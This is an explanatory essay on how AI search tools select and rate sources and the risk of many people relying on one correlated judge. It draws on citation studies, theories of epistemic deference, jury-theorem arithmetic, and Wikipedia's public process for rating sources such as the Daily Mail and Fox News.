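# Letting AI Systems Judge Which Sources Are Reliable, and the Risk of Epistemic Centralization

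## How AI systems come to judge sources

An AI search tool looks up web pages in response to a question, writes an answer, and usually lists some of the pages as sources. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity can all work this way. Suppose someone about to move house asks which internet provider in their new area has the fewest outages. Each provider has a page about its own reliability, a newspaper may have run a test, a regulator may publish measurements, and customers have probably complained on Reddit. The tool goes through some of this, writes a paragraph recommending a provider, and attaches two or three links. A conventional search engine also ranks pages, but it leaves the reading to the user. An AI tool does the reading as well, so it determines both whose evidence the user sees and how much each piece counts.

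Many people now see answers of this sort. In an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 77% of US adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). The share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year, though part of the rise may come from people noticing them more. People who see a summary don't necessarily rely on it. About half of US adults use chatbots for any purpose (Southern, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*), but far fewer use them for news. Only 15% get news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). The pattern is similar elsewhere. In a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, reported by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute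 (2026), weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

People let AI systems judge sources mostly because doing it themselves is slow and takes knowledge that few have. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 39% of those who use chatbots for news said AI is faster than other ways of getting it, and 35% said they use it to compile stories from different outlets. A third ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. That use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low; people who doubt their local papers have reason to want an outside opinion. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. Since only 9% use chatbots for news, that is roughly two in five users, though people tend to overstate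 such habits in surveys.

### From the question to the citation

Each tool is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write. On its own, the model answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step, in which software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes its answer. A source can gain or lose influence on the answer at several points in this process.

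*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) is the closest study so far of how AI systems come to judge sources. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about US home internet every day for 90 days, then sent the questions again through the companies' programming interfaces to see the searches behind the answers. The questions were all commercial and the models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to, say, medical questions put to a larger model.

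A model's preferences among sources start with its training data, months or years before anyone asks it a question. Chen and Koudas had the models list, without searching, the websites they would recommend for each question. About 47% of ChatGPT's later citations went to websites on its model's list for that question, compared with 25% when the researchers substituted the list from a different question. No one at OpenAI needs to have rated those websites for this to happen. Developers do make written choices about training text, such as which collections to license and which pages to filter out as junk, but a preference among the remaining sites can arise solely from how often their names appeared in that text and what they appeared alongside.

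The choice of sources also depends on which pages the tool can reach. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) where they may not go. Compliance is voluntary. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, now disallows every bot that is not on its own list (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The list has more than 60 entries, including three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. The decision is explicit and anyone can read the file, but it concerns money and traffic rather than truth.

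Decisions to block AI crawlers can still change how reliable the available pages are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets by hand. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The effect on today's answers is less certain, because blocking probably affects what a model learns in training more than what it can look up. Sites block training crawlers more often than search crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which covers the 10,000 most popular websites, found that 16.8% block OpenAI's training crawler and 6.7% block its search crawler. Southern (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May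 Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, that the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT users has been reaching sites that disallow it.

The tool then searches, but seldom for the exact words the person typed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website exchanged during answers in the spring and summer of 2026. In three of the four versions they observed, no recorded search repeated the user's question exactly. This rewriting can exclude whole groups of sources. When the question was in Chinese, two of the versions searched only in English about two-thirds of the time, which leaves most Chinese-language pages with little chance of being found, even though nobody rated them poorly. Rewriting can also favor some brands over others. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases if its model would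 have recommended that brand anyway, and in 11% otherwise. For the question about outages, the tool may search for one large provider by name and never find a small local firm.

One version that Jiang and colleagues observed, a slower one that reasons at length before answering, does write out its choice of sources. More than half of its follow-up searches used the operator "site:", which restricts a search to a particular web address. Each choice lasts for only one answer, and the ordinary user does not see it.

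Software then pools the results and sorts them again, a step known as re-ranking. In Chen and Koudas's replay, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those between eleventh and twentieth place, so a page's chance of being cited depends mostly on the sorting. Closeness in meaning to the search explains a little of the order. The rest depends on signals that the researchers could not observe, which may or may not include a score that OpenAI keeps for each website.

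The model now has passages that conflict. The provider's page promises near-perfect service, while the Reddit thread describes a week without any. An operator can give the model a written rule for such conflicts, such as preferring official measurements, but Chen and Koudas gave none. Without one, the model weighs the passages in its internal calculations, where even their order can matter. When Chen and Koudas rotated eight sources through every position, ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model did not show this effect.

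The last choice is what to cite. When pages ranked equally, ChatGPT was more likely to cite the providers' own pages and much less likely to cite Reddit threads. That preference is doubtful when the question is which provider fails least. The cited pages also don't account for everything in the answer. When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, 46% of the time no cited page named it either. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 8.8% of the 2,848 answers on politics, health and the environment had no links.

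The written rules are mostly in publishers' files, licensing contracts, training filters and standing instructions. Between those points, AI systems favor or drop many sources without anyone having written down a rating. These choices also vary from run to run. In Chen and Koudas's replay, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 15% of their cited pages. A website owner who thought the tool undervalued the site would have trouble finding a rating to dispute.

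### Judging the publisher and judging the claim

Source reliability means how likely a source's factual statements are to be true on a given subject and in a given period. The subject and period matter because a provider's website is good evidence of what the provider charges this month but poor evidence of how its network compares with a rival's.

A source-level judgment means accepting or discounting a statement because of who published it, while a claim-level judgment means checking the statement against evidence. Suppose the newspaper in the example reports that one provider had three outages last year. A reader who accepts this because the paper has a good record has judged the source, and one who looks up the regulator's measurements has judged the claim. Checking the claim takes more work and still requires judging a source, since the second reader has to trust the regulator. AI search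 tools mix the two kinds of judgment. Who published a page can help it get into the list of candidates, and the model may then compare what the candidates contain, without any record of whether the publisher or the content determined the answer.

### Few judges and few sources

People who worry about AI search often confuse concentration of citations with epistemic centralization. Citations are concentrated when a few outlets receive most of them. Epistemic centralization occurs when one judge or a few judges that make the same mistakes decide which sources most people see and believe.

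When a thousand local editors each choose, for their own reasons, to print one news agency's reports, the news relies heavily on one source, but a thousand people are still judging it. If the agency's work gets worse, any of them can notice and drop it. The opposite case, in which one judge chooses many sources, is easy to overlook because it looks like variety. In Chen and Koudas's collection, Gemini cited 23,640 different pages on 5,452 websites in answers to questions about home internet. A person who relied on Gemini alone would see a wide range of sources, but faults in its judgment could affect any answer.

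The number of AI models is a poor guide to how many separate judges of sources there are. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed over 366,000 citations from twelve models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Each company's models drew their news heavily from a small number of outlets, but the outlets differed between companies. On a scale where 1 means identical citation patterns, models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58, while models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99. By this measure, the twelve models look more like three judges. Yet one company can also run several. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 11,500 queries in which Google's ordinary results, the AI summaries above them and Gemini had less than a fifth of their sources in common on average. Two tools can also pick different outlets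 and repeat the same error from both, so different sources do not guarantee independent mistakes.

### Three qualities of a ranking

Three properties of source ratings matter regardless of who makes them. Contestability means that affected people can see a rating and its reasons, challenge it, and get it changed. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so about 80% of the sources rated 80% likely to be reliable are reliable. Entrenched bias is a systematic error that persists because later ratings build on earlier ones.

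A ranking can do well on any one of these and badly on the others. Suppose the staff of a rating service score a hundred newspapers as 80% likely to be reliable, and careful checks later find that 80 of them are. The scores are calibrated, but 45 of the 50 local papers pass the checks, compared with 35 of the 50 national ones, so the staff underrate local papers. They keep doing so because they start each year from last year's scores. They also publish no reasons and hear no appeals.

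Suppose the staff now open the process and raise a paper's score whenever it argues its case well. The ranking is now contestable, but if only the national papers can spare someone to argue, their scores may climb to 95% while the share that passes stays at 70%, and the local papers' scores won't change. Suppose instead that the staff discard all the scores each January and start again in private. Old errors no longer carry over, but the new scores may still be far too confident, and nobody outside can object to them.

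### Wikipedia as a comparison

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, has to make the same kind of judgment in public. Its verifiability rule requires that readers be able to check what an article states against a published source, so editors have to decide which sources are acceptable. They debate this on public pages and record the outcome. In 2017, for example, they agreed that the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was generally unreliable. Outsiders can therefore read who objected to a decision and why, measure what happened to the articles afterwards, and train a model on the record. They can do none of this with the ranking inside ChatGPT. The comparison is imperfect because editors choose sources for an encyclopedia and can argue for weeks, while a search tool has seconds to answer a question that may be new to it. Chatbots also often rely on Wikipedia's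 articles, so a mistake that editors make about a source can affect the chatbots' answers.

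## What theory says about relying on one judge

Some philosophers argue that people should defer a great deal to other people's judgment. Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose one person has evidence for a claim, and a second has none but has good reason to think the first has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that the second person's belief in the claim is rational, even if they could not follow the evidence if shown it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred.

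Hardwig adds that the chain of reliance has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Asking other experts to vouch for an expert only makes the chain longer, and the layperson still depends on experts. A person who asks a chatbot which newspaper to trust also adds a link. If the chatbot favors a newspaper because the newspaper's name was common in its training text, the chain may not lead to anyone who examined the newspaper's record.

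Hardwig leaves open how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, which he calls an "excruciating" practical problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a novice can look at:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each
- what credentials and appraisals each has
- what interests might bias them
- how often each has been right before

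On interests, Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks an expert's past record may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A novice can use it because some expert claims become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens.

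An AI search tool could collect all five kinds of evidence about a source faster than a person could, which is a good reason to want one. The user still has to decide whether to trust the tool, and the same five kinds of evidence bear on that decision.

Linda Zagzebski takes a stronger position on deference. She holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons rather than join them, according to *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her 2012 book of that name. Philosophers call this preemption. The main argument for it is that if the authority has a better track record than you, mixing in your own opinion will make you wrong more often. Zagzebski allows an object or even a strategy to serve as an authority, so her view extends fairly easily to software.

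Others doubt that software can qualify as an authority. Most accounts of testimony require that the speaker intend to tell somebody something, and current AI systems probably have no intentions. Rico Hauswald has therefore proposed a wider definition, summarized by Bell (2026) in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, under which an authority is anything whose indications of truth are strong enough that a person should believe what they point to. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. This dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a ranking of sources. Tree rings are worth consulting whether or not they count as an authority, because people know how accurate they are and what can distort them.

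*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that some AI systems are authorities, but argues that people should treat their output as one reason among others rather than let it preempt their own reasons. A human expert may visibly hesitate or reason badly, while an AI system often gives no such sign. Users may also assume that the system has already considered whatever they know. The paper recommends withholding or reconsidering deference when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows evidence of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user knows something the system may have missed. Disagreement between authorities can serve as a safeguard only if another authority has reached its view independently.

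### How a rating can settle a question

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, a source's rating determines how much its claim should change that probability. The rating is expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the source is to make a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. A source that gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, whichever answer is correct, has a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1, or 9. One that gets 75% right has a ratio of 3. When several sources address the same claim, the final odds are the odds before hearing from any of them, multiplied by the ratio of each source that supports the claim and divided by the ratio of each source that denies it. This calculation is valid only if the sources' errors are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed.

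Suppose a newspaper reports that a small internet provider had fewer outages than a large one, and a trade magazine reports the opposite. With no other information, the odds that the newspaper is right start at 1 to 1. If the judge gives the newspaper a ratio of 9 and the magazine a ratio of 3, the odds become 9/3, or 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance. If the judge gives both a ratio of 9, the chance is 50%. If it gives the newspaper 3 and the magazine 9, the chance is 25%. The articles are the same in all three cases, but a tool that has to recommend one provider would pick the small one in the first case and the large one in the last.

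Goldman uses the same rule to show why counting sources can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, then learning that a follower agrees adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who repeats only 40% of what the guru says, as long as they repeat the false claims as readily as the true ones. Suppose a website reprints the magazine's article about outages. A judge who treats the reprint as another independent source with a ratio of 3 will multiply 3 × 3 to get 9, which equals the newspaper's 9. The judge will then lower the newspaper's chance of being right from 75% to 50%, even though the reprint contains no new evidence about outages. A judge of sources therefore has to know who copied whom as well as who is reliable.

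The rule also clarifies the argument over preemption. Suppose an authority is right 95% of the time, a ratio of 19, and a user's own independent hunches are right 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. If the two disagree, the odds that the authority is right are 19/1.5, a probability of about 93%. If they agree, the probability is about 97%. The user should side with the authority in both cases, as Zagzebski says, but with slightly less confidence when they disagree.

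The hunches matter more when there are many users. Eight people's independent hunches against the authority would together outweigh it, since 1.5 to the eighth power is about 26. If all eight people had dropped their hunches as soon as they heard from the authority, nobody could have noticed that the hunches all went against it.

### Five judges, or one judge five times

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the classic argument for having many judges in 1785. His theorem concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If every member has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

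If five judges are each right 80% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 20.48%, that exactly four are right 40.96%, and that all five are right 32.77%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A standard model of this makes one judge an opinion leader whom the others copy with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) connects this model to ordinary measures of correlation. If the other four judges always copy the leader, the majority always matches the leader and is right 80% of the time. If they copy half the time, the majority's accuracy depends on whether they copy on the same questions.

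| What the other four judges do | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Always judge for themselves | 94.2% |
| All copy the leader on the same half of the questions | 87.1% |
| Each copies on half of the questions, chosen separately at random | 83.3% |
| Always copy the leader | 80.0% |

The 87.1% is the average of 94.2% and 80%. Separate copying does more damage because, on any given question, at least one other judge usually copies the leader's mistake, so the majority overrules the leader's mistakes only 18% of the time, compared with 41% when the judges all copy together. Yet the judges who copy separately are less correlated on average (0.35 compared with 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect match). So you can't judge a panel's accuracy from its average correlation alone.

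Judges can also share errors without copying each other. Two people who have never met will make the same mistake if they read the same misleading witness statement, even if they vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more realistic version of the theorem, in which the judges are competent on most questions but not on those where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the evidence supports the right answer, plus half the share on which it supports neither answer. If the available web pages support the wrong answer on one question in ten and the right answer on the rest, the accuracy of a very large panel reading those pages will level off at 90%. Adding more models would not help with the questions it gets wrong, though a new source of evidence might.

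### How often language models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent language models are of one another by comparing 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

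Some wrong answers are tempting to anybody, so even independent models could share more errors than random choice would predict. But the questions don't as easily explain why some models shared more errors than others. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their judgments may therefore become more accurate but less independent.

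Newer studies express the overlap as a number of independent votes. The usual formula divides the number of judges, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.2, that is 10/2.8, or about 3.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a nearly identical result for ten openly available models used as judges. Even when all ten agreed, their evidence was equivalent to that of at most 3.5 independent judges. Using different models helped somewhat, since their error correlations averaged 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training.

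*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provides about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and finds almost no benefit from adding judges beyond the fifth. Weighting the judges differently can't recover the missing information, because none of their votes contain it.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

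These studies show that a panel of models from several companies can be much less independent than its size suggests. However, the models answered exam questions, compared pieces of text or predicted events, and none of the studies had them rate publishers. Experiments that change only the name of the source are better evidence of how models do that.

Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among different models could pick out correct answers to reasoning problems better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning. The benefit depended on how different the models' errors were. The study also defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer, in which case comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

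### When everyone uses the same ranking

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from one pool of candidates, each using either a shared algorithm or its own less accurate evaluators. A firm may do better by switching to the algorithm whatever the others do, yet the average quality of all the hires can fall when every firm switches. If every firm uses the algorithm, a good candidate it underrates loses the chance of being noticed by some other firm's evaluators. The paper shows that this fall in quality can happen under a wide range of standard assumptions, though it doesn't always.

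Later work suggests the danger is smaller, at least in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared algorithm can combine many separate estimates. In its comparisons, a shared algorithm that combined estimates made the best choices, separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. These results suggest that the number of independent estimates behind a ranking matters more than the number of rankings.

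Only one firm can hire a given candidate, while any number of tools can cite the same page, so part of the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model has no counterpart in search. But a candidate overlooked by every firm does resemble a source overlooked by every tool. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Random ranking is an unfair standard, because competent firms ought to agree about unqualified applicants. Still, the simulation shows that a market with many firms and many models can keep turning away the same people.

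An overlooked source may also never get the chance to show that it is reliable. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect when he simulated scientists choosing between two methods and sharing their results. When every scientist saw all the results, early bad luck could lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collected the data that would have revealed the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer but more often settled on the better method. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found this benefit mainly on hard problems, with few scientists, little data or almost no difference between the methods. Judging obscure news outlets is arguably a hard problem of this kind. If every tool ranks a small outlet last, few people will read it and find out that it is accurate.

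Some sources get low ratings because of who they are. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Bell suggests that an AI system could do something similar by failing to take seriously what people write in the idiom of a marginalized group. In the outage example, suppose the newspaper deserves a ratio of 9 but the judge gives it 1, which means ignoring it. The chance that its report is right drops from 75% to 25%, because only the magazine now counts. If everyone relies on a single judge, a speaker it dismisses can't turn to another listener who might judge differently.

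Some outlets deserve their low ratings, so a low rating doesn't prove injustice. A system can also shut people out without prejudice, as ChatGPT does when it searches only in English to answer Chinese questions.

### One very accurate judge

The obvious objection is that one excellent judge is better than a crowd of poor ones, and the arithmetic often supports it. A judge who is right 95% of the time narrowly beats the majority of five independent judges at 80%. The majority of five independent judges at 60% is right only 68% of the time, so one judge at 70% would do better. Matching a single judge at 90% takes about 40 independent judges at 60%. Copying strengthens the case for a single judge, because one judge at 85% beats five at 80% who each copy a leader half the time. Relying on the best judge makes sense if the alternatives are much less accurate or mostly repeat one another.

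The comparison leaves out the option of using the best judge together with the others. Suppose people follow the 95% judge unless at least four of the five independent 80% judges disagree. They will be right 98% of the time, which eliminates more than half of the best judge's errors. This gain depends heavily on the five judges erring independently. If they are copies of one another, the same rule lets an 80% judge overrule a 95% judge whenever they differ, and accuracy falls to 80%. Anyone using a panel this way has to measure how much its members' errors overlap.

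Average accuracy also doesn't measure how errors are spread. If a million people each ask one of many separate judges who are right 95% of the time, about 50,000 get a wrong answer to any given question, and they can find out by comparing answers with friends. If they all ask the same judge, everyone gets the right answer to 19 questions out of 20 and the wrong answer to the other. The difference may not matter much when people are choosing an internet provider. It matters more before an election, because mistakes can partly cancel out only if voters don't all share them.

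A shared error is also harder to detect. When one judge gets a yes-or-no question wrong, an independent second judge who is right 80% of the time will disagree 80% of the time. If the second judge copies the first on half of the questions, that rate falls to 40%, and if it always copies, to zero. Checking disagreements takes effort, though, and most checks will find that the better judge was right. If one judge is right 95% of the time and an independent second judge 80%, the first is wrong in only 17% of their disagreements.

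Models can also misjudge each other's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues had models mark each other's answers, each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The best ranking model available today could therefore have trouble recognizing a better one.

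A single judge's errors are easier to correct once someone has found them, because one correction reaches everybody. A thousand local editors would each have to hear about a bad source and drop it. The case for one judge is therefore strongest where outsiders can find its errors and its owner will fix them.

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that relying mainly on AI to resist misinformation risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, and that AI should instead support public argument among human intermediaries. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén similarly argues that experts should assess the evidence for themselves instead of deferring to one another. Experts who do this will sometimes be wrong where deferring would have made them right, but when they agree, laypeople have more reason to believe them.

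Goldman's test of a judge's track record also requires a check that doesn't depend on the judge. If people check last year's answers by asking the same tool again, its record will look excellent. A regulator's measurements can provide an independent check on answers about outages, but there may never be one for a disputed event in a war.

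## How Wikipedia editors decide which sources to accept

Wikipedia's editors rarely have anything like a regulator's measurements of a newspaper's accuracy, so they settle the question by argument. The *Daily Mail* was the first source they deprecated, meaning that editors should not cite it, with narrow exceptions. Its case became the model for later ones.

### From a disputed citation to a warning message

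A dispute usually begins on a single article, for example when one editor cites a *Mail* story in an actor's biography and another removes it. If they can't settle the matter on the article's discussion page, either can take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where other editors give a second opinion. According to the page's instructions, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard*, the editor should name the source, the article and the exact statement, because a source can be reliable for one statement and unreliable for another. The replies "are not official policy".

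Wikipedia editors sometimes debate whether to trust a source on a single story, as in a July thread in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 303* (2020). An editor had cited CNN for the fact that Fox News published a cropped photograph and later apologized. Another editor, Levivich, objected that CNN makes money when its largest competitor looks bad. Aquillion replied that, by this logic, editors couldn't cite any news story about a news organization. The best evidence came from Masem, who compared CNN's article with other outlets' reports and found nothing exaggerated, apart from two snide closing paragraphs that nobody needed to cite.

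When the same source keeps coming up, an editor can open a request for comment, a formal public discussion that another editor closes by stating what was agreed. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, editors had discussed the *Daily Mail* since at least early 2015. In January 2017 an editor called Hillbillyholiday asked whether to prohibit it. The proposal was for "something just short of blacklisting" (quoted in Mayhew, 2017, *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail*). Editors could still cite the paper if they showed a need for it over other sources.

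Such discussions have no fixed length, but under the guidance on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard they usually run for at least seven days and are ready to close after 30. Any uninvolved editor may close most discussions but must justify the result. Closers weigh the arguments as well as the number of editors on each side. Five administrators, who are editors with extra technical powers, closed the *Mail* discussion that February. They found a consensus that the paper was "generally unreliable" and that editors should generally not cite it, "especially when other more reliable sources exist". Editors who supported the restriction had pointed to the paper's reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication.

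The closers also answered three objections, and BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reprints their answers. Some editors had argued that the *Mail* is reliable on certain subjects, and the closers replied that better sources should exist on those subjects too. They accepted that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, but expected that this would rarely matter. Other editors had complained that the proposal left equally poor sources in use. The closers ruled this outside the question and said people could propose action against those sources separately.

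The first answer works well for a story that several newspapers have covered, but not for a true story that only the *Mail* has published. Editors go further on Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, where they say it may be valid to assume that material found only in a deprecated source is incorrect. That assumption is reasonable if other outlets would have reported the story had it been true. Editors who follow it would still reject an accurate exclusive, so they lose some true statements but have fewer doubtful ones to check.

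Editors record such results on the perennial sources list, a public summary of past discussions about frequently disputed sources. They started the list in 2018. Each entry has a category, links to the discussions, the year of the latest one and a short explanation.

Software enforces some of the decisions. A program called XLinkBot typically removes links to deprecated sources when unregistered users or accounts less than a week old add them. More established editors see a warning when they try to cite such a source, but they can dismiss it and save the edit, which the software tags for others to see. The spam blacklist is stricter and prevents anyone from saving a link to a listed site, unless editors have made an exception for that link. The blacklist is mainly meant to stop link spam, so a listed site's contents aren't necessarily false.

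### What each category permits

The list has five categories.

| Category | What editors may do |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite the source on subjects within its expertise, while still deciding how much weight to give it |
| Marginally reliable | Cite it in some contexts, often after judging the particular use |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person; it may still support uncontroversial statements about itself, and self-published work by established experts is acceptable |
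| Deprecated | Generally not cite it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself or where there is a demonstrable need |
| Blacklisted | Add no links to it without a specific exception |

Wikipedia editors classify a source as "marginally reliable" either when they can't agree about it or when they agree that it is reliable only in some circumstances. Readers can't tell which without reading the explanation beside the category.

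Deprecation also has exceptions. An article about the *Daily Mail* can cite the paper for its own views, and some editors consider *The Sun*, another deprecated British tabloid, reliable for sports reporting. Editors are supposed to review existing citations to deprecated sources one at a time instead of deleting them all.

Editors describe the list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, as a summary of repeated discussions and tell readers to consult those discussions when in doubt. It is not meant to be a register of approved and banned sources. A source may be missing because it is so good or so bad that nobody has asked about it, or because it covers a specialized topic. Editors also tend to deprecate sources that people keep citing or arguing about, so an equally bad source that nobody cites may never get a rating.

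### Ratings that depend on subject and date

In their first major discussion of Fox News, in 2010, editors decided it was politically biased but generally reliable. A biased outlet can still check its facts. In July 2020 they stopped rating it generally reliable on politics and science. They objected to how it played down the COVID-19 pandemic, to alleged misinformation about climate change, and to its reports of "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. Its rating on other subjects stayed the same.

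Two years later an editor called Andrevan asked whether to raise, keep or lower the rating of Fox's website on politics and science, or to deprecate the site. The question didn't cover Fox's television shows. The discussion, archived in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 385*, lasted almost eight weeks and reached 637,011 bytes, according to the *Discussion report* (2022) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper.

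Andrevan listed failed fact checks and false claims about COVID-19, and quoted press reports that Fox had laid off digital reporters and staff in its fact-checking division. Defenders of the existing rating replied that many of the errors appeared in headlines, which editors already treat as unreliable, or on the excluded television shows. One of them, Blueboar, counted Fox's published corrections in its favor. Others argued that every news organization makes mistakes.

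Much of the disagreement was about how to spend volunteers' time. XOR'easter argued that editors had to find a better source each time to tell good Fox stories from bad ones, and that they should then cite that source. Masem saw no need to change Fox's rating, because it already included a caution about contentious claims and nobody had shown that Fox's more straightforward reporting was wrong.

The closer, KevinL, kept Fox in the marginal category, but for a different reason. In 2020 editors had failed to agree on its reliability, whereas in 2022 they agreed that it did not qualify as generally reliable. Editors therefore shouldn't normally rely on it for exceptional claims, but could still use its routine coverage. KevinL gave somewhat less weight to complaints about talk shows, because most outlets keep opinion separate from news, but counted inaccurate headlines because they can reasonably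 affect a source's reputation. KevinL added that discounting the talk shows had not affected the outcome.

By June 2024 Wikipedia editors had downgraded Fox to "generally unreliable" on politics and science. An editor in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 472* (2025) dates the latest request for comment to 2023 and notes that the 2022 decision excluded local Fox stations. Editors would therefore need to judge a local station's reporting on a city council separately, even though it carries the Fox name.

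Wikipedia editors rate CNET, a technology website, separately for three periods. They consider its work from before October 2020, when Red Ventures bought it, generally reliable. They reached no consensus about the next two years, a period in which, they thought, its editorial standards had slipped. They rate its work since November 2022 generally unreliable, because it used AI to produce articles full of factual errors and links that earned it commissions. Editors lowered this current rating in February 2023, after learning about those articles. A single low rating would also have cast doubt on the older work that they still consider reliable.

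Editors also became concerned about other Red Ventures websites that had published AI-generated articles, such as Bankrate. In 2024 they began discussing everything the company owned. A common owner is some evidence of common standards, but weaker than a website's own record of errors. The case for judging the owner is that a company can introduce the same practice on many sites faster than volunteers can review them.

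Editors gave the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, a rating that depends on the subject. In a May 2024 copy of the list, the ADL is generally reliable, though editors were supposed to attribute its labeling of people and groups as antisemitic. A discussion that began that April drew 120 editors over two months and dealt separately with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, antisemitism, and the ADL's database of hate symbols. Opinions ranged from enthusiastic defense of the ADL in all contexts to the view that it was "categorically unreliable".

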